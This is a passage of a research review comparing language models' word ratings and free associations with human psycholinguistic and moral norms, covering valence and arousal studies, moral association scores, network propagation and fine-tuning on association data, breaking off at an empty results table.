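A model can predict a set of human norms better than another set of human norms does and still miss a good deal. Both sets of human averages contain noise, which lowers the correlation between them, and a model's ratings contain much less. A better benchmark is the maximum R² that the ratings' reliability allows, which for Warriner's norms is about .95 for valence and .82 for arousal after the Spearman–Brown adjustment. GPT-4o's correlations of .90 and .74 give R² values of .81 and .55, or roughly 85% of the predictable variation in valence and 67% in arousal. Some of the shortfall may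 arise because Warriner's raters reported their own feelings, while the prompt asked about "a person".

GPT-4o also did better than human associations did with the neighbour method (.86 for valence and .69 for arousal). The sets of words differed somewhat, but GPT-4o saw only six example words, whereas the neighbour method draws on thousands of published ratings. This weakens the case that a language model needs associations to rate words well. Associations might still add something, because the errors from the two sources may differ. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues checked how much of the error in text-based predictions associations could explain, and the same check would work for a chatbot's ratings.

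*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on ANEW, a 1999 set of emotional ratings for English words. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at .90 for valence and .79 for arousal. The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Solar 10.7B, and used photographs as well as words for the models that could process images. Across all comparisons, correlations ranged from .59 to .81 for arousal and from .86 to .91 for happiness.

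They ran each model twenty times with some randomness, as if each run were a participant. In every comparison, the runs disagreed with one another less than people do. A model can therefore predict the average feeling well while giving little idea of how much people differ. The distribution of a model's ratings can also differ from that of people's ratings. In Martínez and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's arousal ratings were more spread out than Warriner's and sat lower on the scale, differences that a correlation largely fails to capture.

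Small models match human ratings less closely. Conde and colleagues gave eight models the original instructions from the Glasgow norms: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Yi 1.5 9B, Occiglot 7B and three versions of Llama with 3 to 11 billion weights. The two OpenAI models did best overall. People rated *bicycle* far more concrete than *bid* (6.81 against 3.42), while the smallest Llama rated them almost the same (4.73 and 4.50). Across the models, agreement with people was better for valence and arousal than for dominance and gender (how masculine or feminine a word seems). Conde and colleagues plotted their correlations without listing the values, so these results show only relative order and give no figure to compare with GPT-4o's .90 for valence.

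The result for dominance was weak, but dominance is also where associations added most to text in the psychNorms test, so it may be the affective dimension with the most room for improvement. However, human norms define dominance in different ways, and a model that uses a different definition from the raters will score badly whatever information it has.

Agreement was lower still on the Lancaster norms, in which people rated how much they experience a concept through each sense. Gemma 2 rated *lemon* at 0.01 out of 5 for taste, while people rated it 4.45 and GPT-4o rated it 4.49. The models that could process images did no better than the others on the vision ratings. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with human data until the researchers fine-tuned the models on examples.

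### Differences between models

Two models can disagree about a word because they evaluate it differently, or merely because one of them tends to give higher numbers. Kriegmair and Wulff separated these explanations using 74.9 million ratings of about 107,000 words on 14 norms. Their ten models all have public weights, and are larger and newer than most of those above: Qwen3 in two sizes, gpt-oss in two sizes, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Falcon-H1 34B, Granite 4.0 Small and Phi-4. Each model rated each word five times per norm. The analysis treats every rating as a sum:

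rating = overall average + consensus on the word + bias of the model + idiosyncrasy + noise

Suppose the average arousal rating is 5 and the models as a group give *riot* an 8, so the consensus adds 3. One model has a bias of 1, meaning that it rates all words 1 point higher than the others do, so it should give *riot* a 9. If it gives 7 on average, its idiosyncrasy for *riot* is −2, and if it answers 8 on one occasion, the remaining 1 is noise.

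On average across the norms, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, with bias and noise making up the rest. Idiosyncrasy was only 4.8% for valence, but 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for gender. Models therefore largely agree on which words are pleasant, but differ more on which words are exciting. These differences are systematic, since a model's deviations on one norm were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other norms than from other models' deviations.

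The arousal figure may partly reflect misreadings of the scale. Kriegmair and Wulff copied the instructions that Warriner's raters saw, in which 1 means excited and 9 means calm, and then reversed the answers. Some of those raters seem to have misread the scale for some words, and if some models did the same, their errors would look like idiosyncrasy.

Averaged over the 14 norms, each model's correlation with people was between .48 and .67. GPT-4o's .90 was for valence alone, whereas these averages include norms for taste, smell, humour and gender. Newer models were therefore far from matching people on everything that word norms measure. For all ten models, the average of five answers matched people better than one answer with randomness turned off, so studies that take a single answer probably understate the agreement a little.

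### Social and moral ratings

Kriegmair and Wulff's norms include the two relevance scales described earlier, for morality and for socialness. The models mostly agreed with one another on socialness. Bias was unusually large on morality, meaning that some models rated words in general as more relevant to morality than other models did. This matters to anyone who uses the raw ratings, but it needn't lower a model's correlation with people's ratings, since adding a constant to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged. Models can also agree with one another but not with people, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes.

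Newer commercial models do well on a more evaluative scale. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 personality adjectives by social desirability, or how favourably other people would view someone with that trait. Each model rated the whole set ten times, in a new order each time, and the averages closely tracked established human norms. Desirability is closer to moral judgement than relevance is, because a desirability scale should put *honest* and *cruel* at opposite ends. But the ratings cover only trait words, and a trait such as *cheerful* can be desirable without being moral.

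Descriptions of people are a harder test than single words. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), people and several models rated written profiles of imaginary people. The models' combined ratings ranked the profiles much as people's did, but the models used the scale differently and disagreed with people about some profiles. The researchers had written the profiles to be attractive, mixed or unattractive, so the broad order was probably not difficult to get right.

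Agreement can be much lower when the differences are subtle. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a panel of language models rated 300 samples of model behaviour. Their ratings correlated at .60 for how guarded a sample was, but at only .14 for how deferential it was. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ratings, because agreement improved substantially once the researchers averaged over all the samples from each model. Even so, a good score on single words is weak evidence that a model can judge the tone of a particular reply.

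### Could the models have memorised the norms?

Many word norms are public, so the ratings that researchers use to test a model may be in its training data. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, call this a chief concern with any model whose training data is secret, which includes most models with public weights as well as commercial ones. A model that had memorised the norms would pass the test even if it could not rate new words.

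Language models certainly memorise some psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions accurately, score them and adjust their answers to reach a target score. But a table of 14,000 words with ratings to two decimal places is much harder to memorise than a short questionnaire whose items appear in many places. The study therefore shows that leakage is possible, but not that it explains the results above.

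Martínez and colleagues' comparison includes a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had fine-tuned on Warriner's ratings, which gives some idea of how a model that relied heavily on one norm would perform. The fine-tuned model's arousal ratings correlated at .92 with Warriner's, but at only .69 with Mohammad's and .60 with the Glasgow norms. GPT-4o's arousal ratings didn't match Warriner's unusually well. They correlated best with Mohammad's lexicon, which is also public, but the correlation was .81, and a model that reproduced the lexicon from memory should score close to 1. It therefore looks unlikely that GPT-4o simply recalled a full set of ratings. Partial leakage is harder to exclude, because a model could have learnt how people use the scale from a few hundred memorised ratings.

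Researchers can rule out copying by testing models on items without published ratings. Martínez and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the valence and arousal of more than 60,000 phrases, for which no large human norms existed. The results were sensible. The most pleasant phrases included *I love you*, *summer vacation* and *best friend*, and GPT-4o rated the last two as calm, so it wasn't simply treating pleasant phrases as exciting ones. Very unpleasant phrases were mostly high in arousal, as unpleasant words are in human ratings. But without human norms, researchers can't check the accuracy of these ratings on a large scale. Another option is to search the training data for published ratings. This is possible for OLMo, one of the ten models that Kriegmair and Wulff tested, because its developers publish its training data.

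Leakage of published norms into the training data would undermine the claim that models can learn how words feel to people from ordinary text alone, but it would be harmless for someone who only wants accurate ratings of common words. If those norms did help, developers have already trained models on a little human behavioural data without intending to.

### What models associate

When a model rates words well, it is answering a direct question about feeling. The prompt in a free-association task doesn't mention feeling, so any affective content in the response comes from the model's own choice of words.

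In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) compared the English Small World of Words data with associations that other researchers had collected by giving the same cues to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three models are small and some way behind the current generation. Zhang and Ma applied the neighbour method to each set of associations, and the table shows how well the resulting estimates correlated with people's ratings. The first three rows cover 8,725 words and the last covers 10,662.

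| Rating | From people's associations | From Mistral 7B's | From Claude 3.5 Haiku's | From Llama 3.1 8B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .86 | .81 | .80 | .77 |
| Arousal | .69 | .64 | .62 | .60 |
| Dominance | .75 | .70 | .69 | .66 |
| Concreteness | .86 | .82 | .83 | .78 |

Human associations did better than every model's on every rating. Mistral's and Llama's associations fell almost as far behind on concreteness as on the affective ratings, so they apparently lacked something more general than feeling. Only Claude's associations had a clearly larger deficit on the affective ratings (.06 to .07) than on concreteness (.03).

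The most likely explanation is that the models' responses are less varied. In the sets of personality, stereotype and moral words that Zhang and Ma examined more closely, people used a wider vocabulary than any model, despite giving fewer responses in total. A hundred participants have had different experiences, while repeated runs of a model use the same weights. Less varied responses give less information about how similar two words are, whatever the property.

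A small Slovenian study gives similar evidence. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) asked three models what each of 20 very pleasant and 20 very unpleasant cue words reminded them of. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and GaMS 9B, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with extra training on Slovenian. The table gives the average valence of the responses, from 0 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant), and the overlap between each model's responses and people's.

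| | Valence after pleasant cues | Valence after unpleasant cues | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .73 | .37 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .78 | .29 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .78 | .29 | 18% |
| GaMS 9B | .71 | .25 | 14% |

The overlaps are weaker evidence against the models than they look, because two groups of people typically overlap by no more than 40%. The valence scores are more surprising. The models' responses were more unpleasant than people's after unpleasant cues, and two of the three models gave more pleasant responses than people after pleasant cues. If anything, the models' associations are too emotional. Vintar and Javoršek attribute this to people often responding with an opposite, which pulls their average back towards the middle, while models almost never do. The models tended to list near-synonyms, such as *risky* and *hazardous* for *dangerous*, while people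 also gave *man* and *dog*. The researchers warn against generalising from only 40 cues.

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) also found that valence varied more among people. The researchers linked words into networks by association and examined the words between two others. In the human network, the words between *feminine* and *forceful* were more negative than those on stereotypical routes, as if people disapproved of the combination, but in Claude Haiku's network they were not. Human associations can therefore reflect an attitude to a combination of ideas, which a model will not reproduce if its responses simply follow the tone of each cue.

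The gap between models and people also depends on the topic and on which people are compared. Besides the poor agreement on religion and nationality, Wulff and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's associations matched some demographic groups better than others, and that the match differed between men and women. Training on pooled associations would not necessarily fix this, since most of the English volunteers are women. No single method reproduces human associations well in every respect. *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested static word vectors and prompted language models on five association tasks, and neither was human-like on all five.

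### How well do associations reflect a model's internal states?

A model that gives poor word associations might lack the information, or the task might bring little of it out. It is hard to tell which is true of a person, but researchers can look inside a language model. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' behaviour with their internal vectors for 5,000 common English nouns. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights and included Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B.

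Each model did two tasks:

- **Free association:** the model gave five associations to a cue, and repeated this 126 times.
- **Forced choice:** the model saw a cue with 16 other nouns and picked the two most related to it. After 313 rounds, it had seen the cue with every other noun once.

Forced choice and free association each yield about 630 responses per cue. The researchers turned the responses into similarities between words, then used representational similarity analysis to compare them with similarities between the models' internal vectors. The average correlation was .43 for forced choice and .18 for free association. Even fastText, which doesn't use the models' behaviour, reached .20. The correlation for forced choice was higher than for free association by about .30 for nouns naming feelings, attributes and thoughts, and by about .13 for plants, animals and food.

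Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to how sparse the free-association data are. In free association a model can give any word, so most pairs of cues share few responses or none, and their measured similarity is close to zero whether the words are moderately related or unrelated. Forced choice makes the model compare each cue with every other noun. Their results on close neighbours fit this explanation. For the five nearest neighbours of each word, forced choice agreed with the internal vectors 20% of the time and free association 18%. For the 200 nearest neighbours, forced choice reached 29%, while free association never rose above 18%.

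The study affects how to interpret Zhang and Ma's result, although it involved no human participants or affective ratings. If a model's free associations reveal only part of how it represents words, and the shortfall is largest for abstract nouns, then associations that predict valence poorly are weak evidence that the model lacks information about valence. The problem may be smaller for the neighbour method than the overall correlations suggest, because that method relies on close neighbours, where free association did relatively well.

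### Stating a feeling and acting on it

A model can hold information in its internal vectors, state it when asked, and use it unprompted, but it can easily do one of these without the others. For example, a chatbot may rate *corpse* as very unpleasant and still put the word in a letter of condolence. The study of 25 models mentioned above found a similar gap between how models describe their own behaviour and how they behave, although it concerned personality traits, not feelings about words. Vintar and Javoršek likewise suggest that answering questions, which developers train chat models to do, may bring out different behaviour from free association.

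High correlations with human ratings show only that a model can state what people feel. The association studies look at a model's unprompted choices, but they use different models from most of the rating studies, and producing single words is very different from writing a letter. A direct test would compare one current model's ratings, associations and ordinary writing for the same words with people's. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether a model's peculiarities in rating words persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict anything else the model does.

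Fine-tuning on associations has little room to improve a strong model's valence ratings, so a small gain would not mean that the training had failed. The training might have a larger effect on which words the model chooses. But a model that already represents *funeral* much as people do could learn to answer *sad* more often without learning anything new about funerals, and counting matching responses alone would not reveal this.

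## Can moral judgements be read from word associations?

Some free associations are moral evaluations. When people respond to *cigarette* with *disgusting* or *wrong*, they judge smoking although nobody asked them to. *Moral association graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2024) used such responses to score how morally relevant a word is. The scores agree only modestly with other measures of moral relevance. Later work found that scores based on a language model's own associations are about as good.

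### Counting moral responses

The method needs a list of moral words, which Ramezani and Xu took from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The dictionary sorts words by the five moral foundations and by virtue or vice. According to *Twentieth century morality*, six researchers made the first version by writing down associations, synonyms and antonyms for each foundation, then deleting words that were only distantly related or whose main meaning isn't moral, such as *just*. So the original dictionary itself came partly from free association. The second version, from 2017, has about 2,000 words, and Ramezani and Xu used 1,705 of them.

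A cue's score is the share of its responses that appear in the dictionary:

MAG(c) = Σ A(c, t) over responses t in the dictionary / Σ A(c, t) over all responses t

Here c is the cue, t is a response, and A(c, t) is the number of participants who gave t in response to c. MAG stands for Moral Association Graph. The table gives a worked example for *cigarette*. The counts are invented, but the four moral words are in the dictionary.

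| Response to *cigarette* | Count | In the dictionary? |
|---|---|---|
| smoke | 80 | no |
| tobacco | 40 | no |
| lighter | 30 | no |
| bad | 20 | yes |
| gross | 12 | yes |
| health | 10 | yes |
| killer | 8 | yes |
| **Total** | **200** | **50** |

The score is 50 / 200 = .25. The formula needs no training, and anyone can see which responses produced a score. But it ignores whether a response is morally good or bad, so *health* counts the same as *killer*. A cue that prompts *kind* and *honest* could score the same as one that prompts *cruel* and *evil*. Like the rating scales for social-moral dimensions, MAG measures how relevant a word is to morality, which is not enough to make a moral judgement.

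Ramezani and Xu also looked for the reasons behind a score. They linked responses that the same participant had given, then searched for words closely connected to the moral ones. For *cigarette*, this produced *cancer*, *unhealthy*, *stink* and *evil*, which fits psychological research on how harm and disgust lead people to see smoking as a moral issue. Across the concepts tested, however, only 15% of the words the method found were on GPT-4's lists of reasons, compared with 4% of the nearest neighbours from word2vec.

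### How well do the scores predict other moral data?

The first test used the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks people in many countries how justifiable they find things such as abortion. Ramezani and Xu compared the answers from the United States, the Netherlands, Argentina and Uruguay with scores from English, Dutch and Rioplatense Spanish associations. In every case, MAG correlated with the answers better than word2vec, a BERT model and GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 was the only model it didn't consistently beat. MAG did worst in Spanish, perhaps because the researchers used Google Translate to make the Spanish dictionary.

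They dropped the sign from the survey answers to match a score that has no direction, so 0 stood for a non-moral issue and 1 for a highly moral one. It matters whether they did this before or after averaging over people. If they averaged first, an issue that divides a country evenly would be scored as non-moral, even though it may be the issue its people feel most strongly about.

The second test used the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), which covers 3,270 words and takes its scores from a crowd instead of experts. Hundreds of Americans read news articles and highlighted passages they felt reflected a particular foundation. A word's score for a foundation is the share of its appearances that readers highlighted. If readers looking for care and harm saw *kill* 50 times and highlighted it 40 times, its care score would be .80. Ramezani and Xu calculated a separate MAG score for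 each foundation, using only that foundation's words, and correlated it with the eMFD score.

| Foundation | MAG | word2vec | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .29 | .28 | .28 |
| Fairness | .23 | .19 | .20 |
| Loyalty | .21 | −.12 | .11 |
| Authority | .30 | .19 | .12 |
| Sanctity | .25 | .22 | .19 |
| All together | .20 | .15 | .20 |

MAG did best on every foundation, but its lead on care was only .01, and it tied with GPT-3.5 when the foundations were pooled. Ramezani and Xu left the pooled row out of the journal version. A correlation of .20 means the scores account for about 4% of the variation in the eMFD's ranking. Some of the shortfall may come from the eMFD itself, because its scores reflect the text surrounding a word in the news. *Hospital*, for example, could easily appear in many passages about care without being a moral word.

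For the third test, Ramezani and Xu scored each text by averaging the scores of its words, and checked whether texts that people had labelled as moral scored higher. They used Reddit posts, tweets, and short social rules, such as that it is kind to make sacrifices to look after someone who is ill. Of the posts and tweets, they kept only those on which the labellers agreed, which removes the hardest cases.

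| Scores from | Reddit posts | Tweets | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAG | .48 | .28 | .24 |
| MAG with emotion words | .26 | .11 | .07 |
| word2vec | .52 | .27 | .24 |
| BERT | .33 | .14 | .07 |
| GPT-3.5 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
| GPT-4 | .38 | .21 | .19 |

The second row replaces the moral dictionary with a list of 626 emotion words. This version did much worse, which suggests that MAG measures something more specific than emotion, though a shorter list will also match fewer responses. The bigger problem for associations is that word2vec, using the same moral dictionary with vectors learnt from text, did about as well as MAG on tweets and social rules and better on Reddit posts.

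GPT-4's low scores don't mean that it was bad at recognising moral texts. The researchers scored texts word by word, apparently with GPT-4 too, so it would have rated isolated words rather than whole tweets. The rival models are also all old. Newer methods that read the whole text do well, at least with training. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to label moral values agree well with people when there are enough training texts and the new texts resemble them.

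### Spreading moral scores through a network

MAG uses only the direct responses to a cue, so it can miss moral connections that run through other words. *Life*, for example, may be linked to *mother* only through *birth*. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, therefore spread moral scores through the whole association network. They did the same for a language model's associations, which allowed a direct comparison with people's.

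The human network came from the English Small World of Words. To build the other, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the same cues and instructions, running each of the 12,216 cues 100 times. They used a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, so that its responses would be nearly as varied as people's. Even so, Llama's network had only about half as many links as the human one (502,174 against 963,043).

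The starting point is 626 cues that are in the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Each of these seed words has five scores, one per foundation: 1 for a virtue, −1 for a vice and 0 if the foundation doesn't apply. All other words start at 0. The scores then change in rounds:

F(t+1) = α S F(t) + (1 − α) F(0)

F(t) is the table of scores after t rounds, with one row per word and one column per foundation. In each round, a share α of a word's new score comes from its neighbours and the rest comes from its own starting score. The matrix S = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2) holds the strength of each link, where W counts how often people gave one word in response to the other and D holds each word's total. Dividing by these totals keeps words with many links from dominating.

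Suppose the network has only three words in a chain, *mother*–*birth*–*life*, with equally strong links. *Mother* starts with a care score of 1, and α is .75. *Mother* and *life* have one link each and *birth* has two, so each link has a strength of 1 / √(1 × 2) = .71 in S.

| Word | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 1.00 | .25 | .53 | .41 |
| birth | 0 | .53 | .13 | .30 |
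| life | 0 | 0 | .28 | .16 |

In the first round, *birth* gets .75 × .71 × 1 = .53 from *mother*, and *life* gets nothing. In the second round, *life* gets a score too. After many rounds the scores settle, with lower scores for words further from the seed.

Xiang and colleagues then subtracted the starting values from the final scores, so that the seed words couldn't inflate the correlation, and correlated the differences with the eMFD. The table also includes MAG's figures for comparison.

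| Foundation | MAG | Human network | Llama network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .29 | .47 | .46 |
| Fairness | .23 | .29 | .32 |
| Loyalty | .21 | .26 | .30 |
| Authority | .30 | .19 | .25 |
| Sanctity | .25 | .39 | .44 |
| All together | .20 | .28 | .29 |

Xiang and colleagues print MAG's loyalty and authority figures swapped. The table uses Ramezani and Xu's own results, which are .21 for loyalty and .30 for authority. With the correct figures, spreading scores through the human network helped on loyalty but clearly hurt on authority.

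The comparison with MAG may not be valid anyway, because the two studies may have predicted different scores. Ramezani and Xu predicted eMFD probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, whereas Xiang and colleagues describe the eMFD's scores as running from −1 for vice to 1 for virtue. The only eMFD scores with that range come from a program that measured how positive or negative the highlighted passages were. If Xiang and colleagues used those scores, their networks were partly predicting the tone of news writing.

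The comparison between the two networks is sounder, because both were tested against the same target. Llama's associations did slightly better overall and on every foundation except care. This weakens the claim that human associations hold moral information that a language model lacks. Xiang and colleagues suggest an explanation that would be consistent with the claim: the eMFD comes from news articles and Llama learnt mostly from text, while people's associations also draw on other experience that such a test can't measure.

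This explanation is plausible but untested. Zhang and Ma's results fit it, since human associations predicted valence better than the same Llama model's did, and valence ratings come from people reacting to single words. But the two studies used Llama associations from different prompting runs, and Xiang and colleagues deliberately made theirs more varied. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by using both networks to predict moral ratings of single words. In the psychNorms study, adding associations to text vectors slightly improved predictions of such ratings.

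### How people's moral associations differ from Llama's

Although the networks predicted the eMFD about equally well, they disagreed about which words are worst. Xiang and colleagues added up each word's scores across the five foundations and ranked the totals. These are the five most negative words in each network:

| People | Llama |
|---|---|
| disgusting | betrayal |
| traitor | prejudice |
| vomit | cheating |
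| hurt | disgusting |
| dirty | discrimination |

People's list leans towards disgust and pain, and Llama's towards unfair treatment. The two lists agree more on the positive side, where *church*, *religion*, *priest* and *holy* are in both top tens.

Xiang and colleagues also list words that scored negative in one network and positive in the other, but most of these differences are tiny. *Abortion*, for example, scored −0.45 for people and 1.5 for Llama, on a scale where *church* scored 62 and 52. *Politician* is a clearer case, at −6.6 for people and 6.5 for Llama.

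The totals can also hide differences between individual responses. *Priest* was among the most positive words in both networks, yet one of people's more frequent responses to it was *pedophile*, which Llama never gave. People responded to *religion* with *war* and *fear*, while Llama's distinctive responses included *rituals* and *scripture*. People's associations with these words contain a moral criticism that Llama's lack, but the many links to other religious words outweigh it. Other distinctively human responses have little to do with morality. For example, people's most frequent response to *prejudice* was *pride*, presumably because of Jane Austen's novel.

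According to Xiang and colleagues, people's associations with negative moral words are also more emotional than Llama's. Across 6,941 words with negative scores, 66% of people's responses counted as emotional, compared with 55% of Llama's. For the 50 most negative words in each foundation, the figures were 67–72% for people and 54–61% for Llama.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a response counted as emotional if it appeared anywhere in the norms of Warriner and colleagues, which include many neutral words. The norms also list words in their base form, so some of Llama's distinctive responses, such as *stereotypes*, *biases* and *prejudices*, would have counted as unemotional unless the researchers first converted plurals to singulars.

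The average arousal of the responses, a more direct measure, was higher for people on sanctity, higher for Llama on authority, and not significantly different on the other three foundations. In Vintar and Javoršek's small Slovenian study, the models' responses to unpleasant cues were more unpleasant than people's, which points the other way.

The evidence is better that people's responses are more concrete than Llama's. Across all the negative words, concrete words made up 42% of people's responses and 36% of Llama's, and the gap was wider for the strongest fairness vices (24% against 12%). Llama's responses were also less concrete on average for every foundation. This fits models' tendency to respond with near-synonyms, because a near-synonym of an abstract word such as *discrimination* is usually abstract too.

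### Immoral or merely unpleasant?

*Vomit* was the third most negative word in the human network, though few people think vomiting is wrong. The sanctity foundation covers disgust, so scores spread from its vices to anything people find revolting. Llama's list, with *betrayal* and *cheating* near the top, looks more like a list of moral wrongs. A model that agreed better with the human network would therefore not necessarily make better moral judgements.

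The dictionary causes some of the trouble. It lists *war* as a virtue, under loyalty, as Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues point out in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*. They used Warriner's valence ratings to correct such cases, counting unpleasant virtue words as negative and pleasant vice words as positive. They also removed thirteen words that people often use without any moral meaning, including *clean*, *order* and *mother*, the seed word that Xiang and colleagues use to illustrate their method.

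Ramezani and colleagues also added a score for direction, which they call moral polarity:

polarity = (P − N) / 2T + 1/2

P and N are the numbers of morally positive and negative responses, and T is the number of all responses. In the cigarette example, *health* gives P = 10, the other three moral words give N = 40, and T is 200. The polarity is −30 / 400 + .50 = .425, just below the neutral value of .50. It is close to neutral partly because most responses to *cigarette* aren't moral. *Health* also raises the polarity, although people who think of it probably mean that smoking damages health.

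Their main aim was to trace how moral associations changed over 150 years. No association data exist for most of that period, so they trained a model to predict association-based moral scores from text. The model combined BERT vectors with counts of how often words occur next to each other, and learnt from American texts of the 2000s. Its predictions correlated at .67 with the relevance scores from people's associations on 937 held-out words, and at .68 with the polarity scores on 843 words. A model trained on a few thousand examples can therefore recover a good part of the moral information in associations from text.

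The model also ranked 117 categories of words, such as crimes and furniture, by moral relevance. Its ranking correlated at .74 with the one from people's associations, while GPT-4o's correlated at .57. This difference doesn't show that GPT-4o judges morality less well, because the test measured agreement with the same association scores that the trained model, but apparently not GPT-4o, had learnt from.

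Checks against other evidence are less convincing. The model gave diseases such as cholera high moral relevance and negative polarity, which Ramezani and colleagues count as a success because earlier research shows that people moralise illness. The result held when they compared diseases with other words of similar valence, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain it. But the moral dictionary contains *health* and *unhealthy*, which makes a high score for diseases likely whether or not people blame the sick. In another check, a product's retail price tended to rise when the model's scores for it became more negative, although earlier studies had found that people will pay less for products they see as morally bad. The researchers note that a common cause, such as a contamination scare, could affect both the scores and the price.

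A lack of moral information probably doesn't explain why current models differ from people on moral questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple linear probes could read moral foundations from models' internal activations, especially in the middle layers. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared models' answers to moral-foundations questions with those of a nationally representative sample of people, and found differences that grew as the models became more capable. More capable models presumably know more about what people think, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause.

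## Does fine-tuning on word associations make a model's affective responses more human?

Hussain and colleagues suggested training language models on word associations but didn't try it. Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang (2026) did so in *ALIGN*, using American and Chinese data, and compared the emotional tone of the models' responses with that of human responses. After fine-tuning, the models gave many more of the responses that people give. In English, the overall pleasantness of their responses also moved closer to the human level, though it was already close before fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the emotional tone of their responses to individual words became more human, because errors on different words can cancel out in the main test.

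### Training on lists of responses

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on word associations from Small World of Words. They used the Mandarin collection from mainland China. From the English collection, they kept only native speakers in the United States, about half of its participants. They randomly split the cues in each collection into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test.

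Because of this split, a model can't do well by repeating lists from its training. But a test cue may have appeared in training as a response to another cue. If *itch* is a test cue, for example, the model may have learnt that people say *itch* after *mosquito*, which strongly suggests that they also say *mosquito* after *itch*.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs one cue with a list of people's responses, the most frequent first. The prompt asks for a comprehensive list of associated words that covers many contexts "without repeating similar concepts". It also sets a minimum and maximum length, which the researchers varied at random to discourage memorisation. For *mosquito*, the answer begins:

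*bite, bug, itch, buzz, malaria, insect, blood, net, fly, annoying*

The list has 79 entries, including *huge in canada*, *valentine* and *doug*. It pools the responses of a whole group of participants, who each gave at most three words. Apart from their order, it treats all responses alike, listing both *bite* and *doug* once. Words that express a feeling, such as *annoying*, *horrible* and *ugly*, are mixed in with the rest. The model isn't trained on ratings, so anything it learns about feeling comes from which words people gave.

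Updating all of the weights made the models overfit and answer ordinary questions less well. Liu and colleagues therefore used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

W is one of the model's tables of weights, and B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same size as W. The rank r, here 64, sets how thin they are. Correcting a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights therefore takes 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the 16.8 million in the full table. The researchers set α to 256, which multiplies the correction by 4, and trained for one and a half passes through the data.

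### Training with a reward

Supervised fine-tuning conveys how common a response is only through its place in the list. Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that developers also use for RLHF, but computed the score with a formula instead of a second model.

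The researchers needed a training task of the right difficulty. They first tried multiple choice, in which the model picked the set of words most closely related to a cue. For *apple*, it had to choose *fruit*, *red*, *pear* and *tree* over sets such as *internet*, *mouse* and *machine*. The untuned models already got nearly every question right, so they had little to learn. Free generation was too hard, because the models' responses were seldom close enough to people's to earn a useful reward.

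They settled on a ranking task, in which the model sees a cue and ten of the responses people gave to it, in random order. It reasons step by step and ranks the responses from most to least strongly related to the cue. The reward is Spearman's correlation between this ranking and the ranking by how often people gave each response. For example, suppose there are only four responses, which from most to least frequent are *bite*, *bug*, *itch*, *buzz*, and the model ranks them *bug*, *bite*, *buzz*, *itch*. Each word is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the reward is 1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × 15) = .60.

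PPO compares this reward with the one predicted by another network, called the critic. If the critic predicted .25, the answer has an advantage A of .60 − .25 = .35, and the training makes it more probable. Each update tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is .2, there is nothing more to gain once the answer has become 20% more probable. PPO also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. Both limits keep a few lucky answers from changing the model too much.

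One of the training examples has the cue *dislike* and this target ranking:

*detest, orange, flavor, displeasure, be well, kid refusing to eat, ugh, boss, peeve, gas*

Few people would say that *dislike* has more to do with *orange* than with *displeasure*. With only about 50 American participants per cue, most of these responses probably came from one person each, which would make their order arbitrary. A model can't learn to predict an arbitrary order, so part of the reward depends on chance.

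### Do the models give more human associations?

The table shows the share of the models' responses to the test cues that matched people's, before and after supervised fine-tuning. Precision at 5 is this share for a model's first five words, and precision at 40 is the share for its first forty.

| Language | Model | Precision at 5, before | Precision at 5, after | Precision at 40, before | Precision at 40, after |
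|---|---|---|---|---|---|
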